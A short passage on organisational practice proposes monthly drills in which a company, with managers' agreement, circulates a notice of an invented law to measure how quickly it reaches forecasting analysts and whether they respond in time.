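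Exercises would give faster results. With the managers' agreement, a company could give one employee a realistic notice of an invented law, then record how long the notice takes to reach the analysts and whether they choose a suitable response before the next forecast. It could repeat this every month in different departments, with and without a register. This tests only whether information reaches the right people in time. To find out how much the forecasts improve, the company still has to wait for real changes and score its responses against the original forecasts.
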